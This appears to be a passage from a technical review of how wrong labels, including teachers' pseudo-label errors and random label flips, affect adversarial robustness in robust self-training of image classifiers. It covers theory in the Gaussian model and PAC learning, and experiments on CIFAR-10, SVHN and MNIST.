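Sanyal and colleagues demonstrated the effect with one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to the two images, flipped some of the labels, and trained an ordinary network until it fitted every label. When the pixel noise was strong enough to make the copies distinguishable, test error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates, while error under a 400-step PGD attack rose sharply. The successful adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, as the theorem predicts. The network learned the correct labels first and was much less vulnerable then than after it had fitted the wrong ones.

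Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about single-class balls, but by a rough calculation their more general theorem needs more than 10^784 training examples for MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Experiments already show the effect with 50,000. They also proved that no better bound is possible without further assumptions. They attribute the gap to real networks spreading a memorised label beyond a tiny region around one image, so that each wrong label makes more of the surrounding space vulnerable than the theorem requires.

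*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) reaches a similar result for linear models with more parameters than examples. The smallest-weight solution that fits the noisy data is vulnerable to adversarial attack, even when the true rule is robust and the solution's ordinary test error is low. Under certain conditions, penalising large weights doesn't solve the problem, because no single penalty strength makes both the ordinary and the adversarial error small.

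These results all concern models trained without attacks. They apply to a pseudo-label error that is isolated among correctly labelled neighbours and that the student memorises. They don't apply to the dark-room cats, because if every cat in the group is labelled "dog", the student can learn one smooth region labelled "dog".

### Human errors do less harm

Paleka and Sanyal also compared random flips with the human errors mentioned above. They trained networks, again without attacks, to fit every label in three versions each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: one with the original labels, one with the human labels, and one with as many random flips as human errors. On both data sets, random flips left the network more vulnerable to PGD than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

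The likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal used a memorisation score, which measures how much worse a network does on an image when it is left out of training. An image with a high score has no close match in the rest of the training set. The images that people mislabelled had higher scores than average.

In one mathematical example, half of the data belong to a few common types and the other half to many rare types. If label flips fall on common and rare types alike, nearly every common type soon contains a wrong label, which endangers all the images of that type. If the same number of flips fall only on the rare types, each endangers only a tiny share of the data, and a classifier can fit every label and still be almost fully robust.

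A good teacher's errors, like human errors, probably fall mostly on unusual images, because an image unlike any labelled one is hard to classify. But a poor teacher that mislabels 45% of the images must also get many ordinary ones wrong.

Random label flips are close to the worst case for a network that fits every label. Paleka and Sanyal compared them with flips on images chosen by an attacker. With twice the perturbation limit and a somewhat larger training set, random flips cause at least half as much adversarial risk as the attacker's flips. Experiments with random flips may therefore overstate how much stability a network loses to more natural errors.

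### What adversarial training does with random flips

The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes adversarial training as making networks robust to label noise. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that correctly labelled neighbours make it hard for an adversarially trained network to fit a flipped label.

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set and trained one network normally and another adversarially. The normally trained network fitted every label. The adversarially trained network's predictions differed from 997 labels, 994 of which were randomised.

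If this experiment used all 60,000 MNIST training images, the adversarially trained network still memorised most of the wrong labels. Of the 9,000 labels in the 15% sample, about 900 would have stayed right by chance, leaving roughly 8,100 wrong. The network fitted all but about 1,000 of these. Nearly all the labels it did not fit were suspect. Zhu and colleagues saw a clear gap on MNIST between how well their network fitted right and wrong labels, so the amount of memorisation probably depends on the training set-up.

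When an adversarially trained network fails to fit a training label, that failure doesn't show whether the image is mislabelled or rare but correctly labelled. Sanyal and colleagues found several cases in which an adversarially trained network misclassified an odd-looking training image and a nearly identical test image, while an ordinary network got both right. In a separate comparison, stronger training attacks lowered a network's accuracy on unperturbed training images from 99.98% to 86.03%, and on test images from 95.25% to 81.62%.

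A wrong pseudo-label on a one-off image may therefore do little harm, because the student would probably have learned little from that image even with the right label. Errors shared by a group of similar images can do more harm, because the student doesn't treat them as exceptions.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can suffer from label noise even if every original label is correct. Dong and colleagues measured robust overfitting, the drop in robust accuracy on new images late in training, by comparing the best and last saved versions of a network under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell from 47.35% to 41.42% on CIFAR-10, from 24.79% to 19.75% on CIFAR-100, and from 17.20% to 15.40% on TinyImageNet.

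Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.67% to 84.91% over the same period, so the whole loss came from a fall in stability from 57% to 49%.

The mismatch between a perturbed image and its original label, which Dong and colleagues blame, can amount to a lot of noise. Suppose a perturbation makes a cat photograph ambiguous, so that "cat" is right with a probability of 90%. Labeling every such photograph "cat" during training is then like having about 10% wrong labels. Their lower bound on this hidden noise grows with the size of the perturbation and shrinks as the original images become less ambiguous.

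To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of adversarial training, they perturbed a fixed set of CIFAR-10 images once, by up to 16/255, and then trained an ordinary network on them, which clearly overfitted. Random pixel noise of up to 80/255, which shouldn't push an image towards another class, caused no overfitting. When they replaced the labels with softer labels predicted by a robust network, the drop in accuracy late in training on CIFAR-10 shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25.

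This hidden noise comes from the perturbation, so it affects both true labels and pseudo-labels. Adding pseudo-labels doesn't necessarily increase robust overfitting. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images and saw no drop in robust accuracy late in training, even though thousands of the labels were probably wrong.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) also proposed an explanation involving memorisation in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. According to Chen and colleagues, Dong's team trained networks adversarially on almost entirely random labels and concluded that robust overfitting comes from memorising labels that put all the probability on one class.

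Adding wrong labels on purpose can help counter robust overfitting. *NoiLin* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) flips a random portion of the labels in each pass through the data. The flips change from one pass to the next, so the network never sees the same wrong label for long enough to memorise it. If the flips are uniform and their rate is η, the average label for an image over many passes gives the true class a weight of 1 − η and divides the rest among the other classes, so the method resembles training on softened labels. A hard pseudo-label from a fixed teacher is the same in every pass, so the benefit of random flips that change each pass is not a reason to tolerate a teacher's mistakes.

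### Random flips against flips between similar classes

Chen and colleagues come closest to testing how structured noise affects adversarial training. They ran Mądry-style adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with 20% or 40% of the training labels flipped. The flipped labels could change to any other class in one version, but only to a similar class in the other, where cat was swapped with dog, deer with horse, truck with automobile, and bird with airplane. All test labels were correct.

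The table gives their accuracies, with stability calculated from the last-epoch figures.

| Training labels | Standard accuracy, last epoch | AutoAttack accuracy, last epoch | Stability, last epoch | AutoAttack accuracy, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.7% | 41.8% | 49% | 47.4% |
| 20% random flips | 76.9% | 29.2% | 38% | 46.0% |
| 40% random flips | 69.2% | 26.7% | 39% | 44.4% |
| 20% similar-class flips | 80.6% | 39.0% | 48% | 46.4% |
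| 40% similar-class flips | 73.7% | 35.7% | 48% | 42.8% |

By the last epoch, flips between similar classes had lowered standard accuracy by up to 12 points and left stability almost unchanged, while random flips had lowered both. At a 40% flip rate, random flips lowered robust accuracy by 15.1 points, about 8 from lower standard accuracy and about 7 from lower stability. Flips between similar classes lowered it by 6.1 points, nearly all from lower standard accuracy.

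The order changes if training stops at the best epoch. At that epoch, 40% random flips lower accuracy by only 3.0 points, and similar-class flips lower it by 4.6. Most of the damage from random flips therefore appears late in training, when networks memorise individual labels. Choosing the best epoch requires correctly labelled images that the network hasn't trained on.

Chen and colleagues also tested TRADES and found a weaker contrast. Under 20-step PGD at the last epoch, stability was 64% with clean labels, 57% with 40% similar-class flips and 43% with 40% random flips. PGD is the safer measure here because the AutoAttack figure for TRADES on clean labels is higher than that for a weaker attack, which suggests an error. Chen and colleagues also lowered the learning rate at some noise levels to keep training from collapsing, so the noise may not explain every difference.

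### Do teacher errors damage accuracy rather than stability?

A possible explanation for these results is that a network can fit random label flips only by memorising them one by one, which puts small pockets of wrong answers among correctly classified images and so damages stability. A teacher's errors would instead move whole decision boundaries. The student would then be wrong over larger regions, but consistently so, and the main damage would be to standard accuracy.

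The similar-class flips support only part of this. They follow the confusions a teacher would make, but the cats relabelled as dogs are still chosen at random, so a network that fits those labels has to memorise them individually. Their mild effect on stability may have a simpler cause. An attacker trying to make a network misclassify a cat will often push the image towards "dog" anyway, and a few extra regions classified as "dog" nearby may not make this much easier.

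Results with real teachers are consistent with the hypothesis but don't isolate the effect of the noise. The UAT++ student of Wu and colleagues had 19 points lower AutoAttack accuracy with 1% of the labels than with 10%. Lower standard accuracy accounts for about 16 of those points and lower stability for about 3. But the student with 1% also had fewer true labels, and no student in that comparison trained on randomly flipped labels at the same error rate.

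A proper test would be to train identical students on labels with a teacher's real errors and on labels with equally many random flips, then measure standard and robust accuracy at the best and last epochs. If the hypothesis is right, the teacher's errors will reduce standard accuracy more at the best epoch, and the random flips will reduce stability more at the last. If stability falls equally in both cases, the hypothesis is wrong.

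The answer also affects how easily the errors can be found. Zhu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels between paired classes and could still pick out the wrong ones by counting PGD steps, even when the training loss no longer separated right from wrong. This works because the network hasn't fully fitted the wrong labels, so PGD needs few steps to move the image away from them. If a student has learned a teacher's error as a rule, a mislabelled image may lie deep inside the wrong class and need as many steps as a correctly labelled one.

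### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own predictions can become trapped in its mistakes, a problem known as confirmation bias. It arises in conventional self-training, which Zhang, Han and colleagues describe as a loop:

1. Train a model on the labelled images.
2. Let it predict a class for every unlabelled image.
3. Add the images whose top class has a probability above a threshold to the training set, with the predicted classes as their labels.
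4. Train again on the enlarged set, and repeat.

Suppose a model assigns a 96% probability of "dog" to a photograph of a cat in a dark room, and the threshold for accepting a pseudo-label is 95%. The photograph enters the training set labeled as a dog. Further training raises that probability and may also push similar photographs that had scored 90% past the threshold. Nothing in this loop removes the original mistake, because the only check on the model's labels is its own predictions.

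A confidence threshold gives limited protection. It removes low-confidence labels, which are wrong more often, but keeps the high-confidence errors that start the cycle. Self-training can still be worthwhile. In experiments by Zhang, Han and colleagues, it produced clearly more accurate pseudo-labels than a teacher trained only on the labelled images and used to label the rest once.

They also trained two networks together and rewarded them for agreeing on the unlabelled images, hoping each would correct the other's mistakes. This improved the labels further, but the advantage over self-training had largely disappeared by the time the number of unlabelled images rose from 20,000 to 30,000. The two networks had gradually come to compute the same function, so they made the same mistakes.

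Robust self-training avoids the loop because it labels the images only once, so the pseudo-labels keep the teacher's mistakes but never pick up the student's. UAT-OT is more exposed to the loop because it uses the student's current predictions as targets. The loop can also occur during the teacher's own training, if the teacher learned from unlabelled images through a method such as FixMatch. Such a teacher usually makes fewer mistakes, but it has trained on some of those that remain, so it may make them with high confidence. Its confidence scores could then be a poorer guide to which labels are wrong than those of a teacher trained only on true labels.

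## Why does theory say that a poor teacher can be enough?

A student that copies all of its teacher's mistakes can't be more accurate than the teacher. Yet Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. each proved in 2019 that, in a simple mathematical model, a student that learns only from a teacher's guesses can become almost perfectly robust. In Carmon et al.'s model, the teacher can be wrong about up to a third of the inputs.

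### The Gaussian model

Both theorems use a model from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. It has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and each input is a list of d numbers:

$$x = y\,\mu + \sigma z$$

Here y is the class, μ is a fixed vector of length √d, z is random noise (an independent standard normal value for each of the input's d numbers), and σ scales the noise. The classes form two round clouds centred on μ and −μ. If every entry of μ is 1, each number in an input averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The attacker may change every number by up to ε.

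A linear classifier has a direction θ and answers +1 whenever θ·x is positive. The best direction is μ, which the learner doesn't know. A simple way to estimate it is to multiply each labelled input by its label and take the average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

Multiplying by the label turns every input into μ plus noise, so the average keeps μ while the noise shrinks. If φ is the angle between θ and μ, and Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal value exceeds t, the two error rates are

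$$\text{standard error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\cos\varphi}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{robust error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\cos\varphi}{\sigma} - \frac{\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\,\|\theta\|}\right)$$

The extra term comes from the attacker, who moves each of the d numbers by ε against the sign of the matching entry of θ. These small moves add up. When μ is all ones, the extra term is between 0.8 and 1 times ε√d/σ for the classifiers considered here.

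### Why robustness needs more examples than accuracy

A classifier needs cos φ to be at least about σ/√d to classify clean inputs reasonably well, and roughly as large as ε to withstand the attack. In high dimensions σ/√d can be far smaller than ε, so a classifier can point almost at right angles to μ and classify most clean inputs correctly, yet fail under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues expressed this as a gap between the number of examples needed for standard accuracy and the number needed for robust accuracy. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled example gives a standard error of at most 1% with high probability. To reach a robust error of 1%, the averaging rule needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. No learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is almost one half, which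 is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose numbers are all +1 or −1, as a stand-in for the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust on this data. But a classifier that first rounds each number back to +1 or −1 removes any small perturbation and needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for both kinds of data that extra examples can at first widen the gap between the generalization errors of robust and ordinary classifiers.

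### The two theorems of 2019

Carmon and colleagues set σ = (n₀d)^(1/4), where n₀ is the number of labels that gives a useful but imperfect classifier. The averaging rule trained on n₀ labeled examples has an expected standard error of at most one third. If every training example has its true label, 4n₀ε²√(d/n₀) examples bring the expected robust error down to 0.1%.

Their Theorem 2 replaces most of those labels with guesses. The teacher is the average over n₀ labelled examples. It labels ñ further inputs, and the student is the average over those inputs alone, each multiplied by its pseudo-label. The student's expected robust error is at most 0.1% if

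$$\tilde n \;\ge\; 288\, n_0\, \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d/n_0}$$

as long as ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds some fixed constant. This is 72 times the bound for true labels, but the factor stays the same however high the dimension. The gap that Schmidt and colleagues found is therefore a shortage of inputs, and unlabelled ones can fill it.

Theorem 1 of Uesato and colleagues hardly involves pseudo-label noise, although its result sounds even more striking. With one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to ε²√d, the robust error is at most 1% with high probability. The theorem assumes that σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, and the proof first uses this limit to show that the teacher trained on one example is more than 99% accurate. In fact, the limit is so strict that the teacher practically never errs on clean inputs. By the error formulas above, it even withstands perturbations of 0.25 until the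 inputs have several hundred million dimensions. The theorem therefore shows how few labels a very easy problem needs. Only the theorem of Carmon and colleagues covers a teacher that is often wrong.

### How averaging cancels wrong labels

Let ỹ be the pseudo-label of an input and e the teacher's error rate. A correct pseudo-label contributes +μ to the student's average and a wrong one contributes −μ, so with plenty of data the average is close to

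$$(1-2e)\,\mu \;+\; \sigma \cdot \text{average of } \tilde y\, z$$

At an error rate of one third, two inputs push towards μ for each one that pushes away, so a third of the signal remains. If the second term averages out, the student still points along μ.

The error from random label flips averages out. Flips that don't depend on the input leave the noise as random as before and only weaken the signal, multiplying it by 1 − 2r at flip rate r. The noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the learner can make up for the flips with 1/(1 − 2r)² times as much data. That is 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as much at 40%, while at 50% no amount is enough.

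A teacher's mistakes depend on the noise. The teacher errs when the noise in an input, measured along the teacher's own direction, is large enough to push the input onto the wrong side. Multiplying that input by its wrong label turns the noise around, so that it points along the teacher's direction. All the mislabelled inputs contribute noise with the same sign, and averaging more of them doesn't cancel it. If t is the teacher's direction at length 1, φ its angle to μ, and k = √d cos φ/σ, the student's average approaches

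$$(1-2e)\,\mu \;+\; \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{k^2}{2}\right) t$$

The second term is a bias towards the teacher, and it doesn't depend on the number of unlabelled inputs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) gives an exact formula for the student's angle in this model. The formula contains the same constant term and another that vanishes as the unlabelled data grow.

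Carmon and colleagues leave this bias out of their proof outline. They write that the variance of the noise term goes to zero as ñ grows, and that the student's angle to μ therefore does too. They are right about the variance, but the angle doesn't go to zero for fixed d and n₀. They are more careful in the full proof, where they treat the teacher's direction separately from the other d − 1 directions. In those other directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-labels and averages away. Along the teacher's direction, they only bound the remaining noise by about σ, however many inputs there are. The theorem holds because σ is small compared with the length of μ when d/n₀ is large.

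### A worked case

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any of the papers. Each input has a million numbers, there are n₀ = 100 labelled examples, so that d/n₀ = 10,000, and every entry of μ is 1. Then σ is 100. Each number carries a signal of 1 and noise of 100, and the attacker may change it by ε = 0.25.

Averaging 100 labelled examples reduces the teacher's noise to 10 per number, which is still ten times the signal. The teacher therefore points about 84 degrees away from μ. It misclassifies 16% of clean inputs. Under attack it misclassifies about 84%, more than if it always gave the same answer.

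With unlimited unlabelled data, the student's average has a signal of length 680 along μ (68% of the original 1,000) and a bias of length 49 along the teacher's direction. It points about 4 degrees away from μ, and the student misclassifies fewer than one in a trillion inputs under attack. The table shows how the student approaches this limit as the number of inputs grows, next to a student trained on the same number of inputs with true labels.

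| Inputs averaged | Angle to μ, teacher's labels | Robust error, teacher's labels | Angle to μ, true labels | Robust error, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78° | 45% | 72° | 15% |
| 10,000 | 56° | 0.01% | 45° | under 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 25° | under 0.001% | 18° | under 0.001% |
| Unlimited | 4° | under 0.001% | 0° | 0.001% at most |

With 1,000 pseudo-labelled inputs, the student is wrong on only 1.7% of clean inputs, down from the teacher's 16%, but it still fails on nearly half under attack. At this stage, the wrong labels do harm almost entirely by shrinking the signal. The student needs about 2.1 times as many inputs as it would with true labels, close to the 2.2 times it would need if 16% of the labels were flipped at random. The bias shows only when there is so much data that no other source of error remains, and by then it is harmless.

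A far worse teacher would also be enough. If the teacher is wrong 45% of the time, barely better than a coin flip, a student with unlimited data is 38 degrees off but errs under attack on fewer than one input in ten million.

In the Gaussian model, a lower share of wrong pseudo-labels doesn't guarantee a better student. Oymak and Gulcu show that discarding the teacher's least confident labels can help in this model. In the worked case, keeping only inputs at least σ from the teacher's boundary cuts the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 16% to 4.4%. But it also selects inputs whose noise lies along the teacher's direction, so with unlimited data the student's angle grows from 4.0 to 5.4 degrees.

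### Irrelevant inputs

Unlabelled collections usually contain inputs that belong to neither class. Carmon and colleagues model these inputs as noise with no μ in it, and let α be the share of unlabelled inputs that are relevant. The teacher still labels the irrelevant inputs, and the student includes them in its average.

Their Theorem 3 shows that the student can still become robust, but the total amount of unlabelled data must grow by a factor of 1/α². If a tenth of the inputs are relevant, the student needs 100 times as many inputs in total, which means ten times as many relevant ones. Carmon and colleagues also proved that the method does need this much data, up to a constant factor. With too few inputs, the student's robust error can be almost one half.

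An irrelevant input adds noise but no signal. If a fraction α of the inputs is relevant, the signal is multiplied by α, whereas randomly flipping a fraction r of the labels multiplies it by 1 − 2r. Making 40% of the inputs irrelevant therefore weakens the signal as much as flipping 20% of the labels.

Irrelevant inputs also strengthen the bias, because the teacher's direction alone determines their labels. If 90% of the inputs in the worked case were irrelevant, the student would be about 45 degrees off even with unlimited data, compared with 4 degrees if all were relevant. The theorem avoids this difficulty by requiring d/n₀ to be larger when α is smaller. Unlike pure noise, an irrelevant photograph from the web may still look like one of the classes.

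### Which assumptions do the work?

The most important assumption is that one direction separates the classes everywhere. Every input carries information about the same μ, whether or not the teacher labels it correctly, so correct labels in one place can make up for mistakes in another. Photographs have no such direction, so correct labels on cats in daylight may not make up for a teacher's mistakes on cats in dark rooms.

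The high dimension also matters, because it makes the teacher's mistakes come from a badly estimated direction in a problem that is itself easy. In the worked case, the two clouds lie 20 standard deviations apart, and a classifier that knew μ would almost never err, with or without an attack. No known CIFAR-10 classifier comes close to that accuracy under attack.

The unlabelled inputs must also come from the same two clouds as the labelled ones. Theorem 3 relaxes this only for inputs without any signal, so it doesn't cover, for example, unlabelled inputs in which the classes have moved to new positions.

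Finally, the student in both theorems never trains against an attack. It takes a plain average, which is enough because, as Carmon and colleagues note, any sufficiently accurate classifier in this data model is also robust. That isn't true of CIFAR-10, where their student trained without attacks was accurate but had no robustness. The theorems explain why unlabelled inputs can replace labelled ones, but they don't describe the training that makes an image classifier robust. Only experiments can show whether very few labels are enough for images, and Gowal and colleagues later challenged the view that they are.

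### What happens if the student fits the labels?

A neural network is trained to fit its labels, which is different from averaging, and in the Gaussian model the difference is large. The teacher's direction reproduces all its pseudo-labels exactly, so a student that minimizes ordinary classification error on unlimited pseudo-labeled data learns the same classifier as the teacher, including its mistakes.

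A robust loss changes this. In the worked case, the teacher's direction fits every pseudo-label on clean inputs, but an attack changes its answer on 84% of them. The true direction μ disagrees with only the 16% of pseudo-labels that are wrong, and an attack barely raises that error. Minimizing robust error on the pseudo-labels therefore favors μ over the teacher's direction. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) builds a general two-stage method on this point.

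A poor teacher might be enough because robust training can filter out the teacher's mistakes when no robust classifier could reproduce them. It can't do this for mistakes that fill a whole region, such as those on the dark-room cats.

### Guarantees without the Gaussian model

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reaches the optimistic conclusion by splitting robust error in much the same way as TRADES. Attias and colleagues studied how far that conclusion holds for two-class problems in PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, where guarantees must hold for every possible distribution of the data.

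The number of labels that PAC learning requires depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is. The usual measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign labels in every possible combination. Attias and colleagues use a stricter count, VC_U, which also requires a classifier to assign the same label to all permitted perturbations of each input. VC_U is never larger than the VC dimension and can be far smaller.

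Their method follows the two stages of robust self-training but changes the first. When it trains the teacher on the labelled inputs, it counts a classifier as wrong on any input where a permitted perturbation can change its answer.

If some classifier in the family has no robust error, the number of labels needed grows with VC_U, apart from logarithmic factors. The method also needs about as many unlabelled inputs as a fully supervised method would need labelled ones. For some families, this reduces the number of labels from arbitrarily large to constant. Ordinary learning has no comparable general reduction, so the benefit comes from requiring robustness.

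The guarantee weakens when even the best classifier in the family has some robust error η. The argument behind it applies to any teacher with error rate e. On the pseudo-labels, the best classifier has a robust error of at most η + e, since it can lose at most the inputs that the teacher mislabelled. With enough unlabelled data the student does at least as well. Going back to the true labels can cost another e, so

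$$\text{student's robust error} \;\le\; \eta + 2e$$

A teacher trained on few labels has an error of about η, which gives the bound that Attias and colleagues prove, 3η plus a small term that shrinks with more data. They also prove that part of this loss is unavoidable when the number of labels is on the order of VC_U, because some problems then force an error of nearly 1.5η even with infinite unlabelled inputs. Reaching η takes at least as many labels as the known lower bound for fully supervised learning.

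This guarantee is too weak to be useful for image classifiers. The robust self-training student of 2019 had a robust error of 37.5% on CIFAR-10, and if η were that large, the bound of 3η would exceed 100%. The inequality does show that, in the worst case, each percentage point of teacher error may reduce robust accuracy by two points. In the Gaussian model, this reduction falls to almost nothing with enough data, so the effect of a wrong pseudo-label depends on the structure of the data.

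*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) simplifies the second stage by comparing the student with the best classifier under slightly larger perturbations. It gives a bound on the unlabelled data for this easier goal but does not change the limits on labels.

Other theoretical work studies when self-training corrects a teacher, without considering attacks. According to *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021), a teacher whose error is below a certain constant can become nearly optimal through self-training on unlabelled data alone, for a wider range of two-cloud problems. According to the survey *Self-Training* (2022), this takes a number of labels proportional to the dimension d and a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to d divided by the square of the remaining excess error.

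*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) gives the result that comes closest to image classifiers. It covers deep networks that fit pseudo-labels while a penalty keeps their predictions consistent between neighbouring inputs, much as the TRADES penalty does. It replaces the two clouds with an assumption called expansion, which says that any small part of a class has enough neighbours in the rest of that class that the part and its neighbours together are larger than the part alone by some factor above 1. If the teacher mislabels a small group of cats, some of their neighbours then have correct labels, and the penalty discourages the student from treating the two groups differently.

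Whether this corrects the errors on dark-room cats depends on which images count as neighbours. Two different photographs rarely lie within 8/255 of each other in every pixel value, so adversarial perturbations link few of them directly. If a dark-room cat's only neighbours are other dark-room cats with the same wrong label, the expansion assumption fails for that group, and the theory gives no reason to expect the student to correct the error.

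## How much robustness is lost when the noise rate is controlled?

In theory, an extra percentage point of teacher error can reduce the student's robust accuracy by almost nothing, as in the Gaussian model, or by as much as two points, as in the worst case that Attias and colleagues allow for. Experiments can narrow this range only if they change the noise and nothing else. That takes care, because a teacher with fewer labels is usually worse, but its student also has fewer true labels to learn from.

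In 2019, three groups ran experiments that changed the pseudo-labels while keeping the student's true labels the same. Two concluded that wrong labels matter little, but the third called label quality the bottleneck of the whole method.

### Random flips and teacher errors on CIFAR-10

Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation and split the rest in half. They used one half only to train teachers. The student trained on the other half, with true labels on 4,000 images and pseudo-labels on 16,000. This let them vary the teacher's accuracy without changing the student's true labels. As the teacher's training set grew from 500 to 20,000 images, its error rate fell from 48% to 7%. In a parallel series of experiments, they used no teacher and instead flipped labels at random to another class.

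The student was a 28-layer network trained with UAT-FT, the variant that applies the pseudo-label directly to the perturbed image. The table gives its robust accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255. The baseline is the strongest method that used only the labelled images.

| Source of the wrong labels | Effect of moderate noise | Lead over the baseline at the highest noise |
|---|---|---|
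| Random flips | Roughly flat from 1% to 20% | 8.0 points, with about 50% wrong |
| Teacher errors | Roughly flat from 7% to 23% | 6.3 points, with 48% wrong |

With random flips, going all the way to 50% cost less than ten points.

Uesato and colleagues measured a gain of 8.0 points with randomly flipped labels and 6.3 points with labels from a real teacher. In their conclusion, they credit the method with the 8.0-point gain "even with nearly 50% error in the base classifier", their name for the teacher, although the random-flip experiment had no teacher. The 1.7-point difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if a teacher's errors do more harm than random ones.

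If the student still led the baseline by 8.0 points after losing almost ten to random label noise, its lead with nearly clean labels was just under 18 points, so the noise may have removed up to 55% of the benefit of the extra images. For teacher errors, the share could be as high as 65%, assuming that the best teacher's labels were no more useful than the cleanest randomly flipped ones. Nearly all of the loss from teacher errors falls between 23% and 48% noise, where each extra point of error lowered robust accuracy by at most about 0.47 points.

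The set-up also made training easier for the student than it would be in practice. A fifth of the student's images always had true labels, so when 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, about 38% of all its labels were wrong. Someone whose teacher is that inaccurate has only about 500 true labels to give the student, rather than the 4,000 used here.

### Why does robust accuracy fall so slowly?

Each percentage point of teacher error lowers robust accuracy by much less than the 0.78 points that Uesato and colleagues measured in ordinary training without attacks. They argue that this is because unlabelled images mainly help the student make stable predictions on new images, and a mislabelled image can still do this. A student trained to label every permitted perturbation of a cat photograph "dog" learns the wrong label, but it also learns to keep its prediction the same under perturbation. The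 noise rate does not affect UAT-OT, which ignores the teacher's labels and trains only for stability.

This may well be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because both the training method and the kind of accuracy change. Robust accuracy is standard accuracy times stability, so a student with 60% stability that lost 0.78 points of standard accuracy would lose only 0.47 points of robust accuracy if its stability stayed the same. Robust accuracy can have fallen that steeply between 23% and 48% noise, but no more steeply. So over that range the robust student may have lost standard accuracy as fast as an ordinary one, with its robust accuracy falling more slowly because it started lower.

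Robustness probably stays flat below a noise rate of 23% because the student is less accurate than its teacher. A teacher's errors limit the student only when the student is about as accurate as the teacher. An adversarially trained network misclassifies 13% of clean images even with all 50,000 true labels, and this student, with only 20,000 images, presumably misclassifies more. A teacher with an error rate of 7%, or perhaps even 20%, therefore probably doesn't limit it yet.

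When half the pseudo-labels are wrong, the student might do better without the teacher's labels. In the group's main CIFAR-10 experiment, which had 32,000 unlabelled images, UAT-OT, which doesn't use those labels, beat the methods without unlabelled data by 12.9 points. If two thirds of that lead remains with 16,000 images, it comes to 8.6 points, more than UAT-FT gained with half its labels wrong.

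### Swapping in the true labels on SVHN

Carmon and colleagues measured the effect of label noise on robustness by comparing students trained with true labels and with pseudo-labels. The 531,000 extra images in SVHN come with labels, so they trained one student with those labels and another with pseudo-labels from a teacher trained on the 73,000 core images. They trained a third student on only the core images. They attacked the students using PGD with 100 steps and ten random restarts, at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and tuned the attack against the pseudo-label student.

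| Training data | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core images only | 75.3% | 94.7% | 79.5% |
| Core and extra images, pseudo-labels on the extra ones | 86.0% | 97.1% | 88.6% |
| Core and extra images, all true labels | 86.4% | 97.5% | 88.6% |

Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised the student's robust accuracy by 10.7 points, and using true labels instead added only 0.4 more. That 0.4 is not much larger than the variation of 0.1 to 0.2 points between training runs. Stability is the same with either kind of label, so the wrong labels slightly reduce robust accuracy by lowering standard accuracy. Carmon and colleagues concluded that "perfect labels are not crucial" for improving robustness.

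This teacher got 3.4% of the test images wrong, but the extra images are easier, and it mislabelled only 1.6% of them, or about 8,500. The swap therefore compares almost perfect labels with perfect ones. Robust accuracy fell by about 0.25 points per percentage point of noise. If the loss grew in proportion, a teacher with 20% error would lower robust accuracy by five points, which is not negligible. But the measured difference is too close to the run-to-run variation to support either that extrapolation or a general claim that robust training tolerates pseudo-label noise.

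In the appendix of the same paper, Carmon and colleagues also report training ordinary, non-robust networks on both sets of labels. Standard accuracy was 98.2% with true labels and 97.1% with pseudo-labels, a loss of about 0.7 points for each point of noise, close to the 0.78 that Uesato and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained student lost only 0.4 points of standard accuracy in total from the same wrong labels. Both losses are in standard accuracy, whereas the CIFAR-10 comparison used two different kinds of accuracy, so adversarial training does seem to reduce the effect of a teacher's mistakes. Part of the reason may be that the robust student would have misclassified some of the mislabelled images anyway.

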